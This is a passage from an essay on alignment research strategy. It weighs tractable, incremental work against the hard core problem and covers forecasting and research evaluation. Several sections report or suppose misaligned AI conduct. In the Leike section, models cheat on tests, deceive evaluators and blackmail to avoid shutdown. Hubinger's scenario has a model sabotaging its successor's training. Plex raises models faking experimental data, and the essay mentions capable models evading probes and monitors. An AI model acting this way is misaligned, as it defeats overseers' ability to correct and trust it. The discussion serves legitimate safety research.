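Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a more direct case in 2022. He went through about a dozen plans and asked whether each, if it worked, would solve what he considers the central problem. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to extend far beyond its training but its alignment will not, which he calls the sharp left turn. Similarly, evolution shaped people to reproduce, but people later invented birth control.

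One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies by considering the simpler task of building a very capable system that reliably makes as much diamond as it can. He thinks nobody knows how to do even that, because a system that made diamonds throughout its training might pursue something else after the sharp left turn. Truthfulness is a harder target than diamond, since it depends on what people understand and on what counts as misleading them. So the plan assumes that someone has already solved the central problem.

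He treats eliciting latent knowledge in much the same way. People might train a second system to read the first one's thoughts, but if the first suddenly becomes far more capable, its new concepts may be too strange for the second to follow. If the second system becomes more capable too, people need some way to keep it honest, which is the same problem they had with the first.

Soares is less critical of interpretability, and wants more of it, but he thinks researchers have set themselves fairly modest targets and that "current progress is consistent with never hitting the more ambitious targets". He is claiming that they would be having about the same successes now whether or not their methods will ever be good enough to reshape a superintelligent mind, so today's successes are weak evidence of eventual success.

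Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, applies the point to a proposal to make image classifiers ask for guidance when they are unsure. He says that making classifiers safe and making superintelligence safe are different problems, like making a bridge safe and making an elevator safe. He warns that calling both problems alignment could create "a false sense of progress on the original problem".

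Rebecca Gorman, one of the researchers behind that proposal, agreed that aligning very capable AI takes more than scaling up the work of making today's systems robust. But she argued that people have to scale the problem down to something they can start on now. Her colleague Stuart Armstrong said that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, perhaps temporarily, and that experiments on classifiers were already producing theoretical insights. These are reasonable arguments for connecting current work to the harder problem, though Soares still couldn't see how the classifier work would help after a sharp left turn.

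Readers can check Soares's argument step by step, which makes it more useful than speculation about flinching. But most of the steps depend on the sharp left turn, which he doesn't defend at length in this essay. He also wrote most of his opponents' lines himself and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of their proposals.

He isn't asking everyone to drop what they are doing. He says he would start to feel hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans, each of which would solve a large part of the problem if it worked. To see why, suppose that each plan has a 1% chance and that the plans succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

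1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With five such plans, it is about 5%. So Soares can expect nearly every such plan to fail and still think more people should try.

### The moon from Ancient Greece

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in the discussion under his essay *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, compares alignment researchers to people in Ancient Greece trying to reach the moon. He likens most of today's leading alignment research to making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses. Other experiments are like mixing random substances, which might one day produce an explosive and later a rocket fuel. Mathematical theories of agents are like early mathematics, which does lead to calculus and then to trajectories, but takes an extremely long time.

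With this analogy, Benson-Tilsen criticizes theory more harshly than one might expect from a critic of tractable work. Most of these activities do contribute something to the eventual rocket, so the share of progress that carries over, *b*, is small but above zero. His complaint is that they are too slow, not that they are useless. He hopes for a much faster approach, which he says nobody has found.

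The analogy is weak evidence because it assumes that alignment is about as far away as the moon was for the ancient Greeks. It also depends on hindsight. A Greek who wanted to reach the moon could not have known that lenses and explosives would matter more than better ladders. That uncertainty could be a reason to support many kinds of tractable, curiosity-driven work.

Benson-Tilsen says that he offers his advice without evidence or justification, and that his only credentials are about a decade of trying to solve the hard problem and mentoring others. That experience gives his account of the work itself some weight. He says the important problems are hard for outsiders to recognise, so people who work on them get less funding and fewer collaborators. He thinks it is fine to avoid these problems for that reason, but he worries about people who take on an easier, related problem and then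 convince themselves that it addresses the hard part.

### The case for tractable work

Alignment researchers don't know which line of work will lead to a solution, so tractability is a good reason to try one before another. The drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight is in a different position, because he knows he lost them in the park.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a researcher who works directly on the target problem has a 0.1% chance of solving it. If she works on a neighbouring problem, she has a 50% chance of solving that, and the solution has a 1% chance of supplying what someone needs to solve the target. Her overall chance of contributing in this way is

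0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%,

which is five times better than working on the target directly. If the 1% were 0.1%, the indirect route would be only half as good as the direct one. So ease matters a great deal, but only in combination with the bridging claim. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay says that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. Another finds the essay insightful but thinks that people with well-developed research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

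In the discussion under the essay, Leo Gao compares Wentworth's charge to the old criticism that better neural networks weren't progress towards real intelligence. Gao thinks those critics had a point about the networks' faults but were wrong to conclude that there was no progress. He also estimates that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference do nothing for general AI, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast, so a field can contain a few projects that matter even if most of its work is useless.

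Wentworth answered that the problem in alignment is not just how much work is bad, but which work becomes popular. Gao replied that AI research had the same problem, since GPT-2, an early language model, was unpopular with many academics and a key paper on the benefits of larger models went almost unnoticed. They agreed about interpretability more than either had expected. Their disagreement there is largely about how much time is left, as Wentworth said the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he thinks it has.

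People who go straight for the hard problem can also waste years. Another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about what the core difficulties are, so most of them must be wrong about at least some. A theorist who stubbornly pursues the wrong difficulty has no failed experiment from which to learn of her mistake. The commenter guessed that such misdirected persistence had done about as much damage in alignment as streetlighting. This is only a guess, but Wentworth's claim about how common streetlighting is also rests on one person's impressions.

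In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike makes the most detailed case for working in steps. Early in 2025, several companies' models were cheating on tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and in experiments most would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo. His team then found that fairly simple additions to the training removed essentially all of one kind of misbehaviour, which did not reappear in later models. He expects the path to an automated alignment researcher to consist of many small improvements like those, so that people can adjust their safeguards as they go.

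This is good evidence that developers can correct faults they can see. Leike also reports that his team focused its oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress on them, and that he doesn't know why. He has an interest in his company's methods looking good, so that admission makes the rest of his account more credible.

A commenter on his essay raised a problem with handing the work to AI systems. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the same error could affect all of it, with no independent group to notice. Agreement among results is weaker evidence when they share a cause, as the alignment researcher's five wins did.

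### People who changed their minds

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two researchers who became much more optimistic around the start of 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

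Testimony like this deserves some weight, because people don't give up jobs or revise public estimates lightly. But both men were impressed partly by how well current models behave, so their changes of mind aren't independent evidence.

Others have moved the opposite way. In *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026), an interpretability researcher recalls a conversation with Stephen Casper, who considers the field one of the least effective ways to pursue AI safety. The researcher found him surprisingly convincing. Researchers have less reason to exaggerate when they criticize their own field, but one persuasive conversation is weak evidence that the criticism is right.

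### Whether lessons from today's models carry over

Much of the dispute is about whether methods that work on current models will work on far more capable ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that ranks how difficult alignment might be. If developers only need to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine. It could also be as hard as the Apollo programme or harder, and Hubinger thinks the evidence so far does little to rule that out. The misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad intentions and misbehaved openly in staged tests, and developers could fix faults like those however hard alignment turns out to be.

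Work on today's models does sometimes give researchers evidence about the harder problem. Hubinger once put the chance of catastrophe from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, at 5–10%. After watching developers scale it up for two years, he lowered that to 1–5%. He still worries more about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which he thinks developers have barely begun.

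Garriga-Alonso argues in the discussion that several predictions of the old pessimistic view have already failed, such as the prediction that AI systems would pass through the human range of intelligence in minutes. Soares had already said that his view doesn't predict much more early evidence than people had in 2022. If so, good behaviour from today's models doesn't refute his view, but he also can't expect these models to convince anyone that he is right.

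Garriga-Alonso also cites an experiment in which people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone, which he takes as a sign that each generation of AI can help people oversee the next. Other commenters who examined the result were less impressed. In one of the tasks, the model had read a story that the people hadn't, while the people were better at noticing when a passage didn't support the model's answer, so each could make up for the other's weakness. People may have nothing left to add once a model is better than them at everything.

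Whether the gap between successive models is growing depends on the units. Suppose four models in a row can do tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The gaps grow from 1 hour to 2 to 4, but they are equal on a logarithmic scale because each model handles tasks twice as long as the one before. A critic of Hubinger's argument pointed out that other measures of AI ability rise in a roughly straight line. Hubinger finds the growth in hours more compelling. Neither has shown which scale tracks how hard it is to oversee the next model.

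In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, plex gives a reason to expect a sharper break. Scientists ordinarily assume that the subject of an experiment isn't trying to fool them. A superhuman system that knows it is in an experiment might fake the data, or choose results that will persuade people. One commenter asked plex for evidence that current methods would fail on such a system, and another asked whether anyone had evidence that they would succeed. Both questions are fair, and so far people have answered them mostly with arguments rather than empirical evidence.

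### Whether there are further chances

The other main disagreement is about what happens after a mistake. Suppose that developers align each new generation of AI with probability *p*, and that when they fail, they can recover with probability *r*. If every generation is alike and independent, the chance of getting through *n* generations without an unrecoverable failure is

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

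With *p* at 0.9 and ten generations, the result depends almost entirely on *r*.

| Chance of recovering from a failure | Chance of getting through ten generations |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 35% |

These figures are also invented, but they show that two people could agree on how good alignment methods are and still disagree sharply about the danger. If today's lessons stop applying to later generations, *p* also falls in those generations, and every figure in the right-hand column gets worse.

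Garriga-Alonso thinks *r* is high. When a bridge collapses, engineers learn from it and build the next one better, and he expects the same with AI. New models are expensive and improve gradually, so he thinks no single model is likely to gain a decisive advantage.

Hubinger agrees that a single new model is unlikely to take over the world directly, but he worries about sabotage. Developers will probably use each model to help design the next. A misaligned model could align its successor to itself instead of to people, and leave any attempt to take power to a more capable descendant. The sabotage might need only a small, simple change to an experiment, such as reversing a plus or minus sign, so the model wouldn't have to write much reasoning that could give it away. Garriga-Alonso expects that the previous model would have time to examine the new one's work, and that probes or written reasoning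 would expose serious sabotage.

People can't recover from a failure they don't notice, so *r* depends partly on how well they can detect failures. Probes, audits and monitoring are among the more tractable parts of alignment research. They could therefore make the world safer by raising *r*, even if they didn't bring anyone closer to knowing how to align a superintelligence. This is also a bridging claim, and it fails if a capable model learns to evade them.

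## Ways to test whether a win bears on the original problem

A researcher can check her own claim that a win bears on the original problem without waiting for her field to agree. She can start by changing the order in which she works. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recalls that he used to begin projects with the easy parts, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan, along with most of his work. He now starts with whatever will tell him most, per hour spent, about whether the project can succeed. These are usually the parts that are quick to try and likely to fail.

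### A project with two parts

Suppose a project needs two parts, each takes a month, and the researcher learns only at the end of the month whether a part has worked. The easy part has a 90% chance of success and the hard part 20%. If either fails, she drops the project. When she does the easy part first, she goes on to a second month nine times in ten, so the project takes her on average

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 months.

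When she does the hard part first, it takes her

1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2 months.

Her chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, either way.

The slower order feels better, because it gives her a success in the first month nine times in ten instead of one time in five. If she takes up one such project after another for a year, these are the averages:

| Order | Parts that succeed | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|
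| Easy part first | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Hard part first | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Anyone who judged her year by the number of successes would prefer the order that finishes fewer projects.

The parts of a real project rarely take equally long. If *p* is a part's chance of success and *t* the time it takes, she should start with the part for which

(1 − *p*)/*t*

is larger, which is the chance of failure per month of work. Here that is 0.8 for the hard part and 0.1 for the easy one. If the hard part took eight months, the two figures would be equal and the order wouldn't matter. If it took longer still, she should do the easy part first.

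A researcher can often learn something without spending the month. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples and looking at them before building a large dataset. She can also put a cheating version of one component into a system to see how well the whole system could work at best. The alignment researcher could have done something similar on paper in January, by imagining that her count of bad answers had already fallen to zero and asking what she would then know about work that nobody can grade. If she would still know little, then learning about that work was the hard part of her problem.

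Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and afterwards he completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes helped too, and this is one person's recollection.

### When the easy part should come first

The calculation assumes that finishing the easy part doesn't help with the hard one. If finishing the easy part first raises the hard part's chance of success from 20% to 40%, she finishes 36% of her projects and spends about 5.3 months (1.9/0.36) for each one she finishes. Doing the hard part first still takes about 6.7 months (1.2/0.18) per finished project. A fairly modest increase in the hard part's chance, from 20% to about 32%, would make the two orders equally fast.

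*Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a short essay on alignment research, warns most strongly about easy parts with quick feedback, because they make people feel that they are constantly making progress. But it distinguishes working on an easy part to make progress on the hard one from working on it to avoid the hard one.

A commenter on the essay objected that a frightening, shapeless subproblem is often a sign that people should rethink their goal. The problem may have no solution, or they may be able to get most of the benefit without solving it. The essay's author replied that this doesn't apply to alignment, because if people got an AI system 90% aligned, it would still kill them. The commenter considered that an open question, and expected good tools for the easy parts to help strengthen an imperfect solution to the hard one. Someone who thinks people can recover from alignment failures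 has more reason to agree with the commenter, since partial solutions are then worth more.

In the two-part example, one failure can also end the project. Steinhardt cautions that a failed experiment may rule out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, so a researcher should find out why it failed before giving up. He doesn't count losing enthusiasm as ruling an idea out. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to prove that it can't work, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic.

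### Guessing the result in advance

Almost nobody has tested Steinhardt's ordering, or the checks that follow, on research teams. The evidence that exists comes mostly from people doing other kinds of work.

To avoid overrating a result, a researcher can write down two probabilities before it comes in: how likely the result is if her approach bears on the target problem, and how likely it is if the approach doesn't. If the two are nearly equal, she can still get a small win, but she won't learn much about the target problem from it. The DeepMind interpretability team uses a similar test in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They ask whether success on a task would make them believe they were closer to the real goal, and look for another task if it wouldn't.

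The alignment researcher could train her model only on questions that ordinary graders can mark, then test it on questions that only specialists can. Suppose the test succeeds if the specialists find half as many bad answers as before, and she gives that a 70% chance if her method carries over to ungraded work and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If she starts with a 0.30 probability that it carries over, a success should raise that to 0.60 and a failure should lower it to about 0.14. Her five earlier wins together raised it only to 0.44. The new test is still a stand-in for ungraded work, because specialists can mark the answers, but a failure in February would have given her evidence that the method doesn't carry over.

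Psychologists have tried a related method called *preregistration*, in which researchers post their hypotheses and plans before they collect data. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. Three earlier comparisons had found a lower share. In one of these, 44% of *registered reports*, for which reviewers assess the plan before data collection, had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. This suggests that the researcher should show her two probabilities to a critic instead of keeping them in a notebook. But psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would explain part of the gap.

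Preregistration is also meant to guard against results that aren't real, which wasn't the alignment researcher's problem. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if every finding in psychology were replicable, the field might only be piling up disconnected results.

### Keeping score

A researcher can also attach probabilities to her predictions and score them later. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average of

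(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability she gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The nine failed predictions in Arnold's first puzzle-game sessions, eight at about 70% and one at 60%, would score about 0.48.

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials to forecast how their own trials would go, then waited for the outcomes.

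| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result in favour of the treatment | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Recruiting enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

On the scientific result, the trial leaders did no better than someone who always said 50%, and on the practical questions they did much worse. Their scientific forecasts were still informative, because a trial that succeeded had a higher forecast than one that didn't about three-quarters of the time. A record of scores would show how optimistic trial leaders tend to be, and anyone who knew that could have adjusted their forecasts and done better. Only 17% of the leaders invited took part, and the figures for scientific results come from 104 trials.

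Each leader made only one forecast of each kind, so Benjamin and colleagues could not see whether scoring forecasts improves anyone's judgement. Arnold's experience is mildly discouraging. Within a couple of hours he got good at a game that trains people to give accurate probabilities, but the skill didn't transfer very well to questions he cared about.

Predictions also can't be scored until the outcome is known, which may take years for the target problem. Until then, the alignment researcher would have to score predictions that follow from her bridging claim, such as that her model will also stop claiming to have checked things when it works as an agent.

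### Breaking the whole plan

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen recommends a game called Builder/Breaker, in which people propose a plan and then look for the reason it would fail. He advises beginners to play it mainly with full proposals for safe AI, because people who examine only components won't learn about "shell games", in which the hard part always turns out to be somewhere else.

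For example, the researcher might propose to make today's model honest, use it to check a more capable successor, and trust the successor if it passes. Her training works on questions that people can grade, so the first step holds up when examined alone. The second step does too, if we assume the first model reports honestly on things people can't grade. Only someone who reads the whole plan will notice that the first step never tested that kind of honesty. Soares examined other people's plans in much the same way.

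Benson-Tilsen suggests breaking five proposals before doing anything else, then inventing one or two and breaking those as well. Steinhardt adopted a similar habit after spending months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, which he could have seen from his data after a couple of weeks. Neither offers evidence beyond experience. This exercise can also mislead, because a clever person can find an objection to nearly any plan, including ones that would have worked.

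### Results and reputations

A researcher who can't test her work against the target usually relies on other people's opinions of it. *How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) distinguishes this from direct evaluation, in which people see whether research achieves something they wanted, as when a method of calculating orbits correctly predicts where a satellite will be. Nobody can directly evaluate alignment research yet, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence. People can only share their predictions about which work will help, and they give more weight to predictions from researchers they respect.

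Ruby calls this *eigen-evaluation*, after the mathematics behind Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if highly ranked pages link to it. In the same way, let *r*ᵢ be researcher *i*'s standing and *a*ᵢⱼ how highly researcher *j* rates *i*'s work. Then

*r*ᵢ = *c*(*a*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*r*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*r*ₙ),

where *c* is a constant. Everyone's standing depends on everyone else's, and the equation has no term for whether the work succeeds. Success can enter only through the ratings, if the people giving them have good reasons.

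If several people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads and disagree, they can go through the steps together and settle on 1,541 without asking who is the most respected. Ruby accepts that evaluation by reputation may be the best method available, but thinks it gets worse as people defer to each other instead of making their own judgements.

Expert opinion can be a poor guide even to questions with quick answers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed NLP researchers pairs of ideas from their own areas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. A majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. The margin of error is about 15 points either way, and the pairs came from published papers, so the worst ideas had already been filtered out. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of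 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4% of the same 45. Nobody could train a similar model to judge progress on the target problem, because there are no such results to train it on.

The alignment researcher's conference acceptance in the autumn was this kind of approval. It is good evidence that her count fell, which reviewers could assess, but it is little evidence for her bridging claim unless they examined that too.

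### Room to explore

Some researchers will object that constant testing against the target would prevent exploratory work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project at Anthropic that began with a vague question about what a model's "Assistant" character is. The team explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. It turned this into measurable tasks, such as resisting jailbreaks, only after that. Jack Lindsey, whose team supervised the work, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. The DeepMind team agrees that the project might have failed if it had started with these tasks.

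*Exploit or Explore?*, a study of structural biology laboratories, also supports exploration. Its simulations suggest that the labs would have produced substantially less and received fewer citations if they had not explored. But these labs could tell whether they had worked out a molecule's structure, so they found out which explorations had succeeded.

As a compromise, the DeepMind team lets people follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether they have found anything. It allows one extension. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team can work under looser rules because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to find.

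The best experiments on this question involve entrepreneurs. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms. Some founders learned to state a theory of their business and test hypotheses drawn from it. They were more likely than the other founders to abandon their ideas, and more likely to change course radically once or twice rather than never or many times.

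Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, followed 382 entrepreneurs from trials in Milan and Turin for up to five years. Those trained to test their ideas dropped weak projects sooner, came up with more new projects and launched a higher proportion of their projects as businesses. Experts rated their abandoned projects no higher than the other group's, so the training doesn't seem to have made them too critical. This is encouraging, but founders can find out within months whether anyone will buy their product. Researchers testing a bridging claim get much weaker signals and might abandon good ideas more often.

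### Keeping the wins

The objection about morale is harder to answer. In the two-part example, doing the hard part first nearly halves the number of successes in a year, and four out of five first months end in failure. People feel setbacks more strongly than successes, and Weick would expect the extra stress to make them worse at this sort of work.

A team could partly avoid this by celebrating when someone shows that an approach fails and why. Such a result can meet Weick's definition of a small win, though it may not feel like one, especially to the person whose approach failed.

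The team could also keep two records. The first would list every win on the neighbouring problem, for people to enjoy, discuss and present in talks. The second would hold the team's current probability that the bridging claim is true, and the team would change that number only after a result for which somebody had written down the two likelihoods in advance. Someone from outside the project should keep the second record, since an outsider has less to lose if the number falls. In the alignment researcher's year, the first record would have grown steadily while the probability in the second stayed near 0.30 until she ran a test like the one with specialists.

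Under this arrangement, the team may enjoy its wins less once it stops telling itself that each one brings the target closer. Progress lifted the moods of Amabile's diarists only when they found the work meaningful. The alignment researcher could probably bear this, because her customers do get fewer bad answers. It would be harder for a team whose results matter only if the bridging claim is true.
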